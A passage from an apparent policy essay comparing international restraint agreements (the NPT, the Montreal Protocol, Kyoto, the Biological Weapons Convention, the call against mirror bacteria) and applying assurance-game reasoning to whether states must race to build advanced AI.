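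The treaty's members could not agree on a response. Their review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also each failed over a single regional issue, according to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026). Members are still bound by the treaty after these failures, but they have no joint position when one of them threatens to leave. The nuclear powers also have less restraint of their own to point to. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, Daily Sabah reported.

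If Iran left and built a bomb, the greatest damage might come from its neighbours' response. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would follow as soon as possible if Iran developed a bomb. Saudi restraint depends on Iran's, and other governments in the region would then have to decide what to expect of both countries.

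## The ozone agreement, and why most treaties do less

Nuclear treaties mostly required governments to forgo weapons they did not yet have, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987 required companies to reduce and later end their production of chemicals that already earned them a great deal of money. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, blew bubbles into foam and cleaned computer chips. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and reported production of CFCs fell almost to zero.

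CFCs seemed ideal because they don't catch fire and aren't poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs also last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where they break up and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer, more cataracts and poorer harvests. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so no country could protect the ozone above it by acting alone.

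### From the first warning to a treaty

American shoppers reacted before any government did. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that they cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, even though DuPont, the largest CFC producer, called the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer speculative. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most sprays. The country had been using nearly half the world's CFCs, and giving up spray cans was a cheap way to use far fewer.

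International talks went badly. From 1983 the United States asked other countries to join its ban on CFCs in aerosols, which would have cost Americans nothing extra. European governments thought the science too weak to justify the expense. They preferred to limit the capacity of CFC factories, according to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to little more than research and cooperation. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957.

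In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut the main CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998, and to freeze halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The 50% cut was a compromise between an American proposal to cut CFCs by 95% and a European proposal to freeze them.

The original agreement was also only a start. Two-thirds of the members can vote to speed up an existing phase-out, and the new date binds every member six months later, including those that voted against it. In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre (2000) credits this procedure with letting members make cuts faster than if they had to ratify every change. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 the rich countries moved their own deadline up to the end of 1995.

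### What each party stood to gain or lose

Inside the Reagan administration, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted deep cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, and the budget office resisted them. A study by the president's economic advisers helped settle the argument. It found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, even by industry's own estimate. The EPA valued the protocol's benefits to Americans at about $3.6 trillion and its cost to them at $21 billion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion.

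Those benefits rest on a forecast of more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165, and nobody can predict public health that far ahead. But even if the estimated benefits of acting alone were sixty times too high, the cuts would still have paid for themselves. Sunstein points out that the United States was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, because cutting its own use was worthwhile whatever other countries did. It still needed them to cut their use too in order to protect the ozone layer. The EPA forecast that half the ozone layer would be gone by 2100 without controls, 49% with American cuts alone, and 1.2% with the protocol.

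DuPont changed its position in 1986. It came out in favour of an international limit and announced that, with the right incentives, substitutes could be on the market in volume within five years. Sunstein considers its reasons unclear, but CFCs were not especially profitable, and American producers were ahead of foreign ones in developing substitutes. Because the substitutes cost more, they would sell widely only if governments restricted CFCs. DeSombre adds that American companies expected stricter rules at home anyway and did not want their foreign competitors to escape them.

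Britain's main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), had no substitutes ready, and the British government opposed deep cuts. European companies also depended on exports, which took about 40% of their production, according to an oral history that the American negotiator Robert Reinstein gave to the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. The Europeans wanted the treaty to limit production only, which would have let them supply their own customers first and leave importing countries short. The Americans wanted it to limit consumption, meaning production plus imports minus exports. Reinstein and a friend from the European Commission worked out over dinner that the treaty could limit both. Their instructions prevented either of them from proposing this, so they got a Swedish delegate to do it.

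European officials suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes for CFCs, and the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, thought the Europeans were protecting ICI. Both suspicions had some basis, but the two sides could still agree on limits that suited both. By 1990 ICI also saw a market for substitutes, and the European Community was asking for a complete phase-out.

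Developing countries used few CFCs but expected to need many more refrigerators. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the global population had produced over 90% of the world's CFCs. Skin cancer threatened their populations less, because it mainly affects people with light skin. The 1987 agreement gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs per person a year, but it provided no dependable funding, and China and India stayed out.

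In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million, with another $80 million to cover China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. *Who will win the ozone game* argues that developing countries had a strong bargaining position over these payments and did not fully use it. Rich countries' own cuts would have achieved little in the long run if China and India had built large CFC industries.

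### How trade restrictions changed the decision to join

Members also agreed to stop trading in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and later to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Reinstein said the aim was to show countries like South Korea that they would not benefit commercially by staying out. Without these restrictions, Korean companies could have kept using cheap CFCs and undercut American refrigerator makers.

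*International Cooperation and the International Commons*, by the economist Scott Barrett (1999), explains why such restrictions can have more effect as membership grows. Barrett argues that cutting pollution may be a prisoner's dilemma, but joining a treaty with trade sanctions is not, because each country prefers to join if enough others do. When a treaty has few members, an outsider can still trade with most of the world. Each new member adds a market that members can trade with and outsiders cannot. Staying out therefore means losing more and more trade, until joining is the best choice for every remaining country.

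Suppose there are ten identical countries. Giving up CFCs costs a country 6 units and brings every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. A country that gives them up therefore loses 5 on balance, whatever the others do, but each country would gain 4 if all ten gave them up. Suppose also that trade in these goods is worth 2 units with each partner, and that treaty members trade only with each other. If *k* of the other nine have joined, a country that joins has trade worth 2*k*, while one that stays out has trade worth 2(9 − *k*). Joining therefore changes a country's payoff by −5 + 2*k* − 2(9 − *k*) = 4*k* − 23.

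| Other countries that have joined | Gain from joining without trade restrictions | Gain from joining with trade restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −23 |
| 3 | −5 | −11 |
| 5 | −5 | −3 |
| 6 | −5 | 1 |
| 9 | −5 | 13 |

Once six countries have joined, each of the others does better by joining too. When four or fewer have joined, the restrictions make joining even less attractive than it would be without them, because a new member cuts itself off from most of the market. The countries are now in an assurance game, where the only stable outcomes are that every country joins or none does.

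Two things helped the Montreal Protocol past this point. The United States gained enough from its own cuts to have reason to go first, as would any country in the example that gained more than 24 units from giving up CFCs. The treaty also took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country risked belonging to a tiny group. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, the first 46 members included all the major producers, and membership became universal in 2009.

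A threat to stop trading works only if others expect the members to carry it out. Barrett thinks this threat was credible because CFC production would otherwise have moved to non-members, undoing the members' cuts and taking their business. Barrett (2008) adds in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the members never had to impose the restrictions. That is a little misleading, since the OECD records that the ban on importing CFCs from non-members applied from January 1990, before China, India or South Korea had joined. But no large market stayed outside for long. Members never restricted goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as computer chips, because experts concluded in 1993 that detecting such goods would cost more than it was worth.

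Trade pressure also helped hold members to their promises. When Russia threatened not to comply in the 1990s, other members hinted that they would restrict trade with it, and Barrett reports that this worked. Russia also received aid to close its CFC plants, so trade pressure may not have been the only reason it complied.

Barrett doubts that payments alone could have secured cooperation, because rich countries can be as tempted to avoid paying as to avoid cutting. On this view, the Multilateral Fund mattered largely because it made the threat fair to countries that had done little to cause the problem. Payments can also lower the tipping point, which helps when a group is close to reaching it. In the example, paying each new member 4 units would lower it from six countries to five.

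### What people expected beforehand

Barrett remarks that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. In 1987 CFCs were involved in $28 billion worth of American goods and services a year, and more than $128 billion worth of installed equipment relied on them. American industries uniformly argued that no acceptable, affordable substitutes existed. According to Sunstein, an international agreement seemed highly unlikely even in 1985.

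Some of this pessimism was self-fulfilling. Around 1980, when new American rules looked unlikely, DuPont had shelved its research on CFC substitutes because few customers would pay more for them while CFCs remained legal. Governments hesitated to restrict CFCs without substitutes. The prospect of regulation gave companies a reason to resume their research, and many American industries then gave up CFCs faster or more cheaply than anyone had predicted.

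The ozone hole changed minds before scientists could fully explain it. When governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to a 50% cut in CFCs, they were acting on a plausible theory, a frightening image of the hole and a growing belief that they could afford to fix the problem. Six months later, in March 1988, a panel set up by NASA confirmed that CFCs were the main cause, and DuPont announced within two weeks that it would stop making them. The panel's finding helps to explain why the treaty's members soon went beyond the 50% cut.

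DeSombre thinks conditions were unusually favourable, even though success looked unlikely. The harmful chemicals were man-made and had a limited range of uses, scientists resolved the main uncertainties fairly quickly, and some of the largest CFC producers were also the leading developers of substitutes. Negotiators in the early 1980s could not have known most of this.

### The CFC-11 discovered in 2018

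The protocol relies on governments to report their own production, and by 2010 even developing countries were supposed to have stopped making CFCs. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that atmospheric CFC-11 had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, although countries were reporting almost no production.

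In 2019, Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues traced at least 40–60% of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Monitoring stations on South Korean and Japanese islands had recorded spikes of the gas in air arriving from eastern China, and the researchers used models of how the wind had carried it to locate the sources. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

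China stepped up inspections and acted against illegal producers. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their pre-2013 level, and global emissions had also dropped sharply.

Scientists could detect the violation from outside the country, as they could with nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But it had gone on for several years, and nobody could confidently locate the rest of the increase, because much of the world has no monitoring station downwind. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman also list a rise between 2017 and 2021 in emissions of HCFC-141b, another chemical the protocol restricts.

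### Why the Kyoto Protocol achieved less

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–12. It set no limits for developing countries. The US Senate had voted 80 to 2 in 1987 for strong action on ozone, but a few months before the Kyoto meeting it voted unanimously against any climate agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Sunstein attributes the difference mainly to prominent estimates at the time of how each treaty would affect Americans.

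| Policy | Benefits to the United States ($ billion) | Costs to the United States ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 |
| Montreal's cuts by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 |
| Kyoto's cuts by the United States alone | about 0 | 325 |

The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars. The Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. They estimated that complying would have cost the United States more than it gained, even if everyone else had complied.

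The table exaggerates how much the two problems differ. The EPA gave unusual weight to benefits in the distant future, and Sunstein accepts that doing the same for climate change would greatly increase the value of cutting emissions. The Kyoto figures also cover only one weak treaty, whose benefits are far smaller than those of solving climate change. Magraw (2008) replied to Sunstein that the comparison understates a more basic difference: far more human activities cause climate change, and countries would have to change far more to stop it.

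Kyoto also had no effective enforcement. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could first insist on a looser limit for that period, or leave the treaty. Canada, whose emissions in 2005 were about 30% above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011 and faced no penalty.

Sunstein expected many other countries to miss their targets, but Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part fully had complied, nine of them by buying credits from elsewhere. Global emissions kept rising, however, and compliance was less of an achievement than it sounds. Emissions in Russia and eastern Europe had collapsed with their economies before anyone signed the treaty, and their generous limits left them with unused allowances to sell.

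Members of a climate agreement could not easily have copied Montreal's trade restrictions. Making almost any product releases some greenhouse gas, so they would have had to restrict nearly everything non-members sold or calculate the emissions from making each item. Trade pressure is easier to apply to a few identifiable products, which matters for proposals to use it in an agreement on AI. Barrett recommended separate climate agreements for particular gases and industries. He suggested that one modelled on Montreal could control hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that had replaced many CFCs. In 2016, Montreal's members agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons.

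### How often treaties work

Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence on treaties in general. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders. About 82 of those studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically, co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work*. The team's plan, published beforehand in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included comparisons by policy area and by enforcement, so the team is less likely to have picked those comparisons because of the results.

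Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, the Global Strategy Lab team's own summary, reports that treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, shipping and security were not associated with measurable progress. York University's *Do international treaties actually work* (2022) quotes Poirier as saying that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful effects, including more child labour.

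Trade treaties may do better because a country that breaks them harms particular partners, and those partners can retaliate against it alone. Barrett cites American steel tariffs that broke world trade rules. The United States dropped them in December 2003, shortly before the European Union was due to impose tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida. A country that pollutes the atmosphere harms everyone a little, so no single victim has as much reason to punish it.

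Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only treaty design choice in the review that seemed able to improve results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The Global Strategy Lab concludes that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement.

That is too sweeping, partly because the most successful treaties can be the hardest to evaluate. Many studies compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not. For the ozone agreement, this comparison would miss the benefit of a thicker ozone layer to non-members, and any changes countries made before joining because of threatened trade restrictions. The claim that the children's convention increased child labour is doubtful because nearly every country has ratified it, leaving few non-members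 for comparison.

An average can also hide large differences between treaties. A treaty that repeats what governments already intended to do will have little effect, and Barrett notes that this could explain why countries usually comply with the treaties they sign. The review's result is a good reason to doubt a new treaty if we know nothing else about it, but it is weaker evidence against a treaty whose members would gain from joint restraint and could detect cheating. The Global Strategy Lab itself wants better and broader studies.

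The result on enforcement is a correlation, which may arise because governments accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already want to keep. Even if oversight does nothing without penalties, penalties may still require it, since members cannot punish a violation they do not know about. Barrett warns that adding penalties to a draft treaty can lead governments to weaken its obligations so that they never face the penalties.

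## The biological weapons ban and the call not to build mirror bacteria

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise never to develop, make or stockpile germs or toxins as weapons. The convention has no inspectors or penalties of its own, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly expanding its own weapons programme. In December 2024 a group of scientists asked that nobody create mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would all be mirror images of the normal ones. A state that breaks the weapons ban may hope for a military advantage, whereas anyone who makes mirror bacteria may endanger themselves along with everyone else, and would gain little even if the bacteria turned out to be harmless.

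### Why the United States gave up its weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American offensive biological weapons programme. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the factories without requiring any other country to do the same. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) calls the decision "highly unusual and unanticipated".

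Nixon's advisers saw little military use in biological weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may spread to the attacker's own side, and the United States could already answer any attack with nuclear weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who lobbied the administration, added that germs might become a cheap weapon of mass destruction, and that by perfecting them the United States would show poorer countries how to threaten it. Public anger over herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam also gave Nixon a political reason to give up the weapons. He didn't need to trust the Soviet Union to do so, because it looked like the best choice whatever the Soviets did.

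This helps explain why the treaty had no verification. Britain, which had also ended its programme, proposed a ban on biological weapons alone, separate from the slower talks on chemical weapons. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971, then settled the final text with the United States. Leitenberg records that the two governments dropped on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. Soviet leaders disliked foreign inspectors, and American leaders had little reason to insist on inspections for weapons they had already renounced.

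Inspection would also have been difficult. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory use much of the same equipment, so inspectors would have had to judge the owner's intentions, as with nuclear reactors. The treaty instead lets members complain to the UN Security Council if they suspect another member of breaking it, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before the ban was signed, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved what Leitenberg calls a massive expansion of the Soviet programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the decision largely to two men. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo and knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West in the new field of genetic engineering. Former colleagues credit him with saying that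 nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". He may never have said it, but most of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that he was the project's most influential advocate.

The other man was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. He had to overcome officials in the defence ministry who thought a country with so many nuclear weapons did not need biological ones. Nixon's advisers had reached the same conclusion about their own country. The superpowers were in similar positions, but the people who would benefit from a biological programme had more influence in Moscow than in Washington.

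Fear of the United States helped them. Ovchinnikov could argue that the American military would soon use genetic engineering to make weapons, and the KGB told scientists in secret laboratories that the American programme had never stopped. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials could say that the work had moved to universities and companies, and no tour of the old sites would disprove it. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers had access to the truth, but they also often exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons. The American threat was probably a sincere belief for some officials and an excuse for others.

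The American government made the lie easier to believe. Leitenberg describes how the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to feed the Soviets false information about American weapons research. After November 1969, this included a claim that the United States had a secret germ weapons programme. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggests that such stories may have led to a large expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. In 2014 Leitenberg concluded from interviews that the messages had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true if the messages enlarged one part of a programme that the Soviet Union would have built anyway. Neither conclusion is secure, because the Russian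 government still keeps the records of the original decision secret.

The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites. At least seven or eight factories were kept ready for war, and together they could have begun making thousands of tonnes of weapons material within a year of an order. The spray tanks and bombs could not have reached any part of the United States except Alaska, so Leitenberg infers that the likely targets were in Europe and China.

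Western governments learned the extent of this mainly from the director of a Soviet laboratory who defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close the programme. Politburo papers show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it, but he denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and agreed to open military laboratories to American and British visitors. Russian negotiators dragged out the talks on these visits until the talks ended in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Nobody outside Russia knows whether all the offensive work stopped, or when.

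### What a false promise costs

Pessimism about agreement can be self-fulfilling, but the Soviet programme shows that raising a state's confidence in agreement helps it only if that confidence is justified. In the assurance game described at the start, a state that puts the other side's chance of restraint at 80% expects a payoff of 2.4 from restraint and 1.8 from racing, so it restrains itself. If the true chance is 10%, its restraint is worth only 0.3 on average, and racing would have been worth 1.1.

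A state's signature on a treaty is evidence of honesty only if cheats are less likely to sign than honest states. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is honest. If honest states and cheats would both sign, the rival's signature leaves that chance at 50%. If the treaty includes inspections that deter two-thirds of cheats from signing but no honest states, a signature raises the chance to 75%. The 1972 treaty deterred hardly any cheats from signing, so the Soviet signature was very little evidence of honesty.

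Nixon had already decided to disarm before the treaty negotiations finished, so the United States was not tricked into it. But the treaty gave nobody the right to go and investigate warning signs in another country. In 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists, including Meselson, found this plausible. In the early 1990s he led a team that traced the deaths to a leak from a military site, but the answer would have mattered most in 1979.

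The ban has also had benefits. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. The treaty's effect is hard to prove, since many armies may have agreed with Nixon's advisers that germs make poor weapons. The ban may also have made the Soviet arsenal less useful. Because the biological programme was illegal, it was even more secret than the nuclear programme. Zilinskas thinks only a few people in the General Staff knew about its expansion, which would have made it hard for officers to train with the weapons. But secrecy also protected the programme from Soviet politicians, and military officials routinely lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo.

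A ban that nobody can verify may still be worth having, as long as its members keep funding vaccines, disease surveillance and intelligence as if some of the others were cheating. Persuading a government that agreement is achievable does harm if the government then stops taking these precautions.

### The verification talks of 2001 and 2026

After the Soviet admissions, the treaty's members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to check compliance. The draft would have required them to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits, and allow investigations when another member accused them. In July 2001 the United States rejected it. American officials said it would not catch a determined cheat, and visitors might learn the secrets of drug companies and biodefence research. Supporters replied that imperfect checks would still make cheating harder. In December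 the American delegation proposed disbanding the negotiating group, and the members suspended their conference.

Both sides of the dispute over inspections had a point. The Soviet Union had hidden dozens of sites, and inspectors visiting declared sites might have missed many of the hidden ones. But refusing inspections left other governments unsure what the United States was doing. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American defence researchers had secretly built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment, to see whether terrorists could do the same. The government called this lawful defensive work. A foreign inspector might have struggled to distinguish it from preparation for an attack, and without inspectors, other governments had only the American assurance to rely on.

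Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when members set up a working group to agree by consensus on ways to strengthen the treaty. By late August 2026, they had agreed on 93.5% of the group's draft report, formally or informally, and had five days of formal talks left, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The last session begins on 7 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*.

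Agreement is further off than the 93.5% figure makes it look. None of the text binds anyone until the members accept the whole report, and in August some delegations refused to confirm paragraphs they had already accepted informally. Russia and Iran have raised the most objections in recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over exports, in which some members want easier access to biological materials and equipment and others want to keep the right to refuse sales. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty, using AI for verification. But in August 2026 American delegates questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

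Even if members agreed to the whole draft, it would not provide inspectors. It would create one body to review new science and another to help members with peaceful biology, but its section on verification mostly lists topics for future talks. The science body could still be useful. The working group's chair opened the August session by mentioning reports that people had used AI to design viruses unknown in nature. But if a government took the draft's adoption as proof that other members were complying, it would repeat the mistake of 1972.

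### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life, because all these molecules would have to reverse at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

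In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that mirror bacteria should not be built. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have only weak defences against mirror bacteria. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack them either. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They stressed that their analysis was uncertain and that most of them had begun as sceptics.

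The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to two of them, who later described the warning in Think Global Health. Some had spent years working towards mirror life. Katarzyna Adamala, the first author listed, had belonged to a project to build a mirror cell and gave it up. These scientists were more credible than a signatory to the weapons treaty because they were abandoning something they had wanted and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

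They asked governments and institutions not to permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and asked funders to say publicly that they would not pay for it. They also wanted to stop people from making the most important components, such as a complete mirror genome, and suggested monitoring sales of some ingredients. They did not accept engineered safeguards as a solution, because laboratories have accidents and because once somebody had made a mirror bacterium with safeguards, somebody else could remove them. But they wanted work on individual mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting medicines, to continue without new restrictions.

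Publicity carried a risk, because it could interest people who had never considered the idea. The Soviet weapons programme had learned a good deal from American books and carelessly published military reports. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a commentary published with the warning, argues that the threat is avoidable "only if we have common knowledge of it". This seems right while nobody can make mirror bacteria, because scientists who had not heard of the danger might have gone on working towards them in good faith, and nobody could yet use the warning to produce them.

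### The response in 2025 and 2026

The scientists' request soon gained support. In February 2025, many participants at a meeting on the future of biotechnology signed an appeal against creating mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee later recommended a worldwide moratorium as a precaution. The organisers of the warning also arranged international meetings to examine it, including ones in Manchester and Singapore announced in *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) responded to a workshop on the safety and security of mirror life.

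Governments moved more slowly. In November 2026 the research organisation RAND published Glickstein (2026), *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, which explains the basic science to officials who may be new to the subject. It estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years, and describes policy discussions as still "emerging". Few people work on those policies. James Smith, who co-wrote the *Science* article, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a newcomer could probably become their country's expert on mirror life policy within a few weeks or months. The problem is neglected mostly because it is new, and hardly anyone has tried to solve it and failed.

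Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the biologist John Glass, another of the article's authors, as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with the title. But Ireland reports that prevention is proving harder than one might expect. Scientists readily agree not to build the organism but disagree about which earlier steps to forbid.

Ting Zhu, a leading Chinese researcher on mirror molecules, has argued that mirror bacteria are far beyond present abilities and that fear of them should not hold back work on the molecules. Some chemists want to build a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins because it could produce medicines more cheaply, but building it could also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. The American biologist Andrew Ellington compared a ban to outlawing the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later.

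Others doubt that mirror bacteria would do well in nature, where much of the food would have the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues accept that this would be a handicap, but think many environments contain enough food that mirror bacteria could use. Researchers can study some of the risk safely, for instance by testing how immune systems react to single mirror molecules. Such tests may not predict what a whole living organism would do, and making one to find out would create the danger. Because a mistake could be irreversible and the organism offers so little, it makes sense to require strong evidence of safety before anyone makes it. That argument is weaker against mirror-image machinery for making proteins, which has medical value and is not alive.

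### Why early restraint was easier

Biologists had agreed to hold back before. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. In 2015 an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies from gene-edited embryos before scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos.

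| Restraint | Who could break it | What they might gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biological weapons, 1972 | Many governments | A secret weapon, and money for the biologists who made it | The Soviet Union broke it for about two decades |
| A pause in some DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Many laboratories | Discoveries, and eventually new medicines | Scientists apparently kept to it until safety rules replaced it |
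| No gene-edited babies, 2015 | Many laboratories with access to fertility clinics | Fame for being first | One scientist broke it within three years |
| No mirror bacteria, 2024 | Nobody yet | A scientific first, and medicines that others can make without it | Untested |

The 1974 pause was short, and its supporters expected to resume the work. It also bound only those who cared about the opinion of other scientists. Soviet biologists attended the Asilomar meeting while their government was building a secret weapons programme based on the same genetic techniques.

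He Jiankui needed only a small team and modest funds to create gene-edited babies. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans but did not raise the alarm publicly. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, which may deter others, but the punishment came after the births.

Mirror bacteria would cost far more. Smith estimated $500 million to $1 billion, given the state of the science in 2025, which an individual working in secret could hardly raise. Few laboratories work on the necessary science, and no company has a product to defend. The scientists who would have to stop can be confident that their rivals are not about to overtake them. They hardly need that confidence, because if mirror bacteria are as dangerous as the warning suggests, making them is a mistake whatever anyone else does, so the belief threshold is zero.

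That holds only for people who accept the warning. A scientist who thinks it is exaggerated may expect a famous discovery and little danger, and the cost of making mirror bacteria will fall as biology advances. Suppose ten groups could make them and each had a 1% chance a year of doing so. The chance that at least one would succeed within 20 years would be 87%. With only two groups, it would be 33%. Adamala and colleagues want to keep the number of capable groups small by restricting access to the components as well as the finished organism, so the restrictions their critics most dislike may become the most important ones.

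## Are states bound to race for advanced AI? What the models say

No state has built superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual work, so nobody can study how governments behave as they approach it. Researchers instead set out what the United States and China might gain or lose by building it, and use game theory to work out each side's best choice. They reach different answers largely because they assume different gains and losses, most of which nobody can measure in advance.

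### The case for racing

The argument for racing is that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that one country's restraint would not stop its rivals. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums this up as "if we don't build it, then they will", before disputing it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for racing in an influential series of essays in 2024. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts that in the same year a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI means AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as skilled people.

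Two Washington research institutes cite competition with China as a reason not to halt AI development. The American Enterprise Institute warns in *Stop the AI Pause* that stopping unilaterally might erode democracies' advantages over China, and notes that the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation argues in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026) that China would keep developing AI even if the United States stopped.

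These are good reasons not to stop alone, but they don't show that a race is inevitable, because stopping alone is the worst outcome in an assurance game as well as in a prisoner's dilemma. A race would be inevitable only if the United States wanted to race even when it knew that China had stopped. An agreement on AI could include the inspections that the biological weapons ban lacked.

Dasdan thinks a state does better by racing whatever the other side does, and cites the war in Ukraine as evidence. Both sides there went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on governing weapons. But countries already fighting each other have less reason than any others to hold back, so the war is weak evidence about two rivals at peace.

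### How the danger changes the game

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace tested the case for racing with a simple game. She thought people worried about AI had been too quick to dismiss the idea of slowing it down.

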